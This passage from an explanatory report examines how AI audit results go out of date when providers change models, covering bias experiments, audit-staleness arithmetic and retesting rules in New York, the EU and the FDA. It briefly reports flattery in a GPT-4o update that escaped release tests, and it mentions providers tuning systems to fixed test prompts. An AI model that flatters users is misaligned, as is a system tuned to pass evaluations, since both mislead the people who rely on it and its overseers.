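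DeepSeek's preference also changed form. The original model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. Among founders who received money, the difference in amount fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who remeasured only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

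### A bias can outlast the evidence for it

Facchini explains these results with a theory called evidence anchoring, which depends on two questions. One is whether the property belongs to a single model or to a class of models, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. The other is whether the organisation responsible for the system also controls when the model changes.

If the insurer runs its own copy of an open-weight model, a test result applies to that copy until the insurer changes something. If a provider runs the model, the provider decides when to change it, and the earlier result then no longer applies. A flaw peculiar to the old model may disappear along with the evidence for it. A bias shared by the whole class of models will probably recur in the next one, though it may be larger or smaller, and the customer will have no current measurement of it.

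An expired finding of bias is a reason to look for the same bias in the successor, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of its size. Facchini suggests testing a property across a provider's successive models to see whether it persists. The alternative is to give customers more control, through stable versions, guaranteed notice of changes and a record in every response of which model answered.

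The experiment gives limited support to the theory. Facchini formed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data, and describes those rounds as a consistency check rather than a confirmatory test. Facchini also wanted a test case that was large and present in every model, which made persistence more likely from the start. The advantage for French names disappeared, so other biases may not last either.

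The October round was a better test because Facchini had predicted the direction of the effect in a written plan beforehand. Six models each judged six different pitches, including ones for accounting software and a physiotherapy app. The preference for elite education was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence that the preference persists across pitches and providers, though only for one kind of decision.

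### Expiry by calendar

A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce because anyone can read it, but the system may change the day after the test. A simple model shows how much this matters.

Suppose changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance that at least one has arrived by *t* years after an audit is 1 − e^(−*rt*). If audits recur every *T* years, averaging this chance over the whole interval gives the share of time for which the latest audit is out of date:

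1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*))/(*rT*).

With one change a year and annual audits, *rT* is 1 and the share is 37%. With quarterly audits, *rT* is 0.25 and the share is 12%.

| Changes per year | Annual audits | Quarterly audits | Monthly audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 7% | 2% |
| 1 | 37% | 12% | 4% |
| 2.2 | 60% | 23% | 9% |

These rates are realistic for commercial endpoints. Hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues implies at most about 0.6 changes per endpoint per year under its strict rule, and their later daily monitoring implies a little over two.

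The table counts every change as material, so any change makes an audit out of date. If only one change in four affects the property the auditor tested, 2.2 changes a year become 0.55 material ones, and the share of time an annual audit is out of date falls from 60% to 23%. Real changes also tend to cluster, as when a provider releases a faulty update and then repairs it. For the same number of changes a year, clustering reduces the time an audit is out of date, because the later changes in a cluster affect a result that has already expired.

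If each quarterly audit takes two months to publish, the latest published result is always between two and five months old. With one change a year, this delay means the result is out of date 25% of the time instead of 12%.

### Expiry by event

The alternative is to let a result count until something relevant changes. This avoids retesting an unchanged system, but somebody has to notice the change and tell the evaluator.

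Suppose a provider reports half of its changes, chosen at random, and the evaluator retests immediately after each report. The latest result is out of date whenever the most recent change went unreported, which is half the time. With one change a year, an annual audit without any reports would do better. An annual audit plus a retest after every reported change would do better still, leaving the result out of date about 18% of the time, half the figure for annual audits alone.

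Providers' current promises are too weak to let a test result's expiry depend on events alone. Facchini read the public documents and contracts of five developers and Together AI, and found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes to it. Some developers promise notice of retirement in their documentation, which they can edit at any time. OpenAI and Mistral state that they give six months' notice for generally available models, but each gave three months for its model in the study. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in this case.

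Retirement notices also cover only some of the changes to a system. Providers give a date when they replace a model, as Google did when it announced in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash would go to 3.8 Flash from 8 October 2026. They rarely give dates for changes to the software around a model that keeps its name. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers flagged safety-relevant changes in their changelogs.

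### Existing rules for retesting

Regulators already use both kinds of expiry. None of the rules below covers every AI system, but they show who has to notice that a result has expired.

| Rule | What triggers a new test | Who must notice | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's bias audit law | A year has passed | The employer | In force since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act on substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a change of purpose | The system's provider, or another company that modifies the system | Duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027 or August 2028 |
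| EU AI Act on post-market monitoring | No fixed event, but monitoring may reveal a need | The system's provider, helped by reports from organisations that use it | The same dates |
| US predetermined change control plans | Each change listed in the plan | The device's manufacturer | In use, with an approach to generative AI under discussion |

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must commission an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary of the results. If a vendor replaces the model the day after the audit, the employer does not have to test again until the year is over. Auditors normally use records of past decisions, so the results may describe an earlier version of the tool even when they are first published.

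Employers also need not act on a poor audit result, according to city guidance described in National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, although they may still face claims under other discrimination laws.

Enforcement has been weak. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the city's enforcement agency reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while a State Comptroller audit in December 2025 found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The agency has a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) expects it to enforce the law more aggressively in general.

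The EU AI Act ties reassessment to changes in the system. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must assess whether the system complies with the Act before selling it, and again after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not require a new assessment, even for a system that keeps learning. The provider must also collect data on the system's performance throughout its life.

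These duties have not started. In June 2026, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act* notes that the postponement does not change the substance of the risk-based rules.

The Act is hard to apply when a company builds its product on someone else's model, because the company has to monitor the product but the model's developer decides when the model changes. The Act requires a written agreement between the two on the information the company needs, and this agreement could include advance notice of model changes. Facchini found no fixed notice period in the Act.

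The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a law of 2022, it can avoid repeated reviews by submitting a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model on scans from a new type of machine.
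2. A protocol for making and testing each change, including the results the new version must achieve before release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without another review, provided each one passes the agreed tests. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new review. This avoids much of the argument over which changes matter, because the manufacturer and the FDA decide that before the first change.

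It works less well for a device built on a general-purpose language model, because the manufacturer cannot plan changes that another company will make. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. Accepting more uncertainty would make undetected changes more dangerous. The paper is not official guidance, and the comment period ended on 19 October.

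### Triggers for language models

Laws often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without saying how much behaviour must change. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing these words with three triggers, each with its own consequence:

- A capability trigger applies when benchmark scores or refusals shift beyond a set threshold, or when a dangerous ability appears for the first time. The provider must then repeat the full evaluation.
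- A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The provider must update its documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider alters a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the tools. The provider must log and disclose the change within a fixed time.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it requires no measurement. It would have covered all three of Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in 2026 if the provider counted the code that deleted old reasoning as a component. But it works only if the provider knows that something has changed. A fault in serving software might go unreported for weeks, and an agent's memory can grow without anyone altering a component.

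The capability trigger is partly circular, since a provider must test the new version to find out whether it needs testing. The provider could run a short set of tests on every version to decide when the full evaluation is necessary, but these would catch only the problems they cover. OpenAI's release tests, for example, missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update. The drift trigger might have caught it, but the proposal would have required OpenAI only to update its documentation. After a large drift, someone should also read a sample of the new answers and decide whether to repeat the safety tests.

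Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They acknowledge that providers could tune a system to the fixed prompts while its behaviour changed elsewhere, and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones. They also suggest legally protecting outsiders who test systems in good faith, since many providers' terms of use could otherwise stop them.

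Nobody has yet established how far a system can deviate from its baseline before it needs a review or correction. For their March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers. Participants wanted thresholds for deviation, but they also asked whether anyone had recorded a baseline to measure it from. The report leaves open whether monitoring should happen on a schedule, in response to events, or both, who should do it, and when testing of an old model can stop. Because the report collects practitioners' opinions and does not measure how common each problem is, it is better suited to showing that guidance is missing than to deciding what that guidance should be.

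The insurer can decide in advance which test results each change affects. A new model, filter, tool or memory setting would cancel the result for customer privacy. A new page about flood claims in the system prompt would cancel the result for the accuracy of flood advice and call for a brief check that the assistant still protects personal details. Every result would also expire after a fixed period, in case a change went unnoticed.

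### The burden of retesting

The main objection to frequent retesting is the time and resources it requires. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops mentioned computing, staff and paperwork, and one said that getting a field study approved could take months. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist their triggers for similar reasons. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the EU already places excessive demands on high-risk systems and that the postponement only bought time. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

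Some tests are much easier to repeat than others. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 answered one complete set of 5,400 questions for Facchini in 66 minutes. A provider could run automated tests like this on every new version. A year-long study of users or a search for dangerous abilities by outside experts takes far more time and money, so repeating it after every small change would be impractical.

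Required retests could also discourage safety fixes. Suppose the insurer's assistant has 10,000 conversations a day and reveals another customer's details in one of every 1,000. The provider has a new filter that would prevent this, but a full retest takes three weeks. If the rules forbid release until the retest is complete, the assistant will reveal details in another 210 conversations. A provider might also combine small changes into one large release to avoid repeated tests, which would make it harder to find the cause of a new fault.

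This is a good reason not to make every fix wait for a full test, but fixes still need testing because they can cause new faults. Anthropic's removal of an old workaround did so in 2025, and a new privacy filter could block customers from seeing their own claims.

A rule could let the provider release an urgent fix before the full test if it first runs a short automated test, keeps the old version ready, and completes the full test by a deadline. Less urgent changes could follow a plan agreed in advance, as with medical devices. Few retesting rules yet apply to language models, so it is unknown how often they delay safety fixes. Regulators could find out by requiring providers to record when each fix was ready and when users received it.
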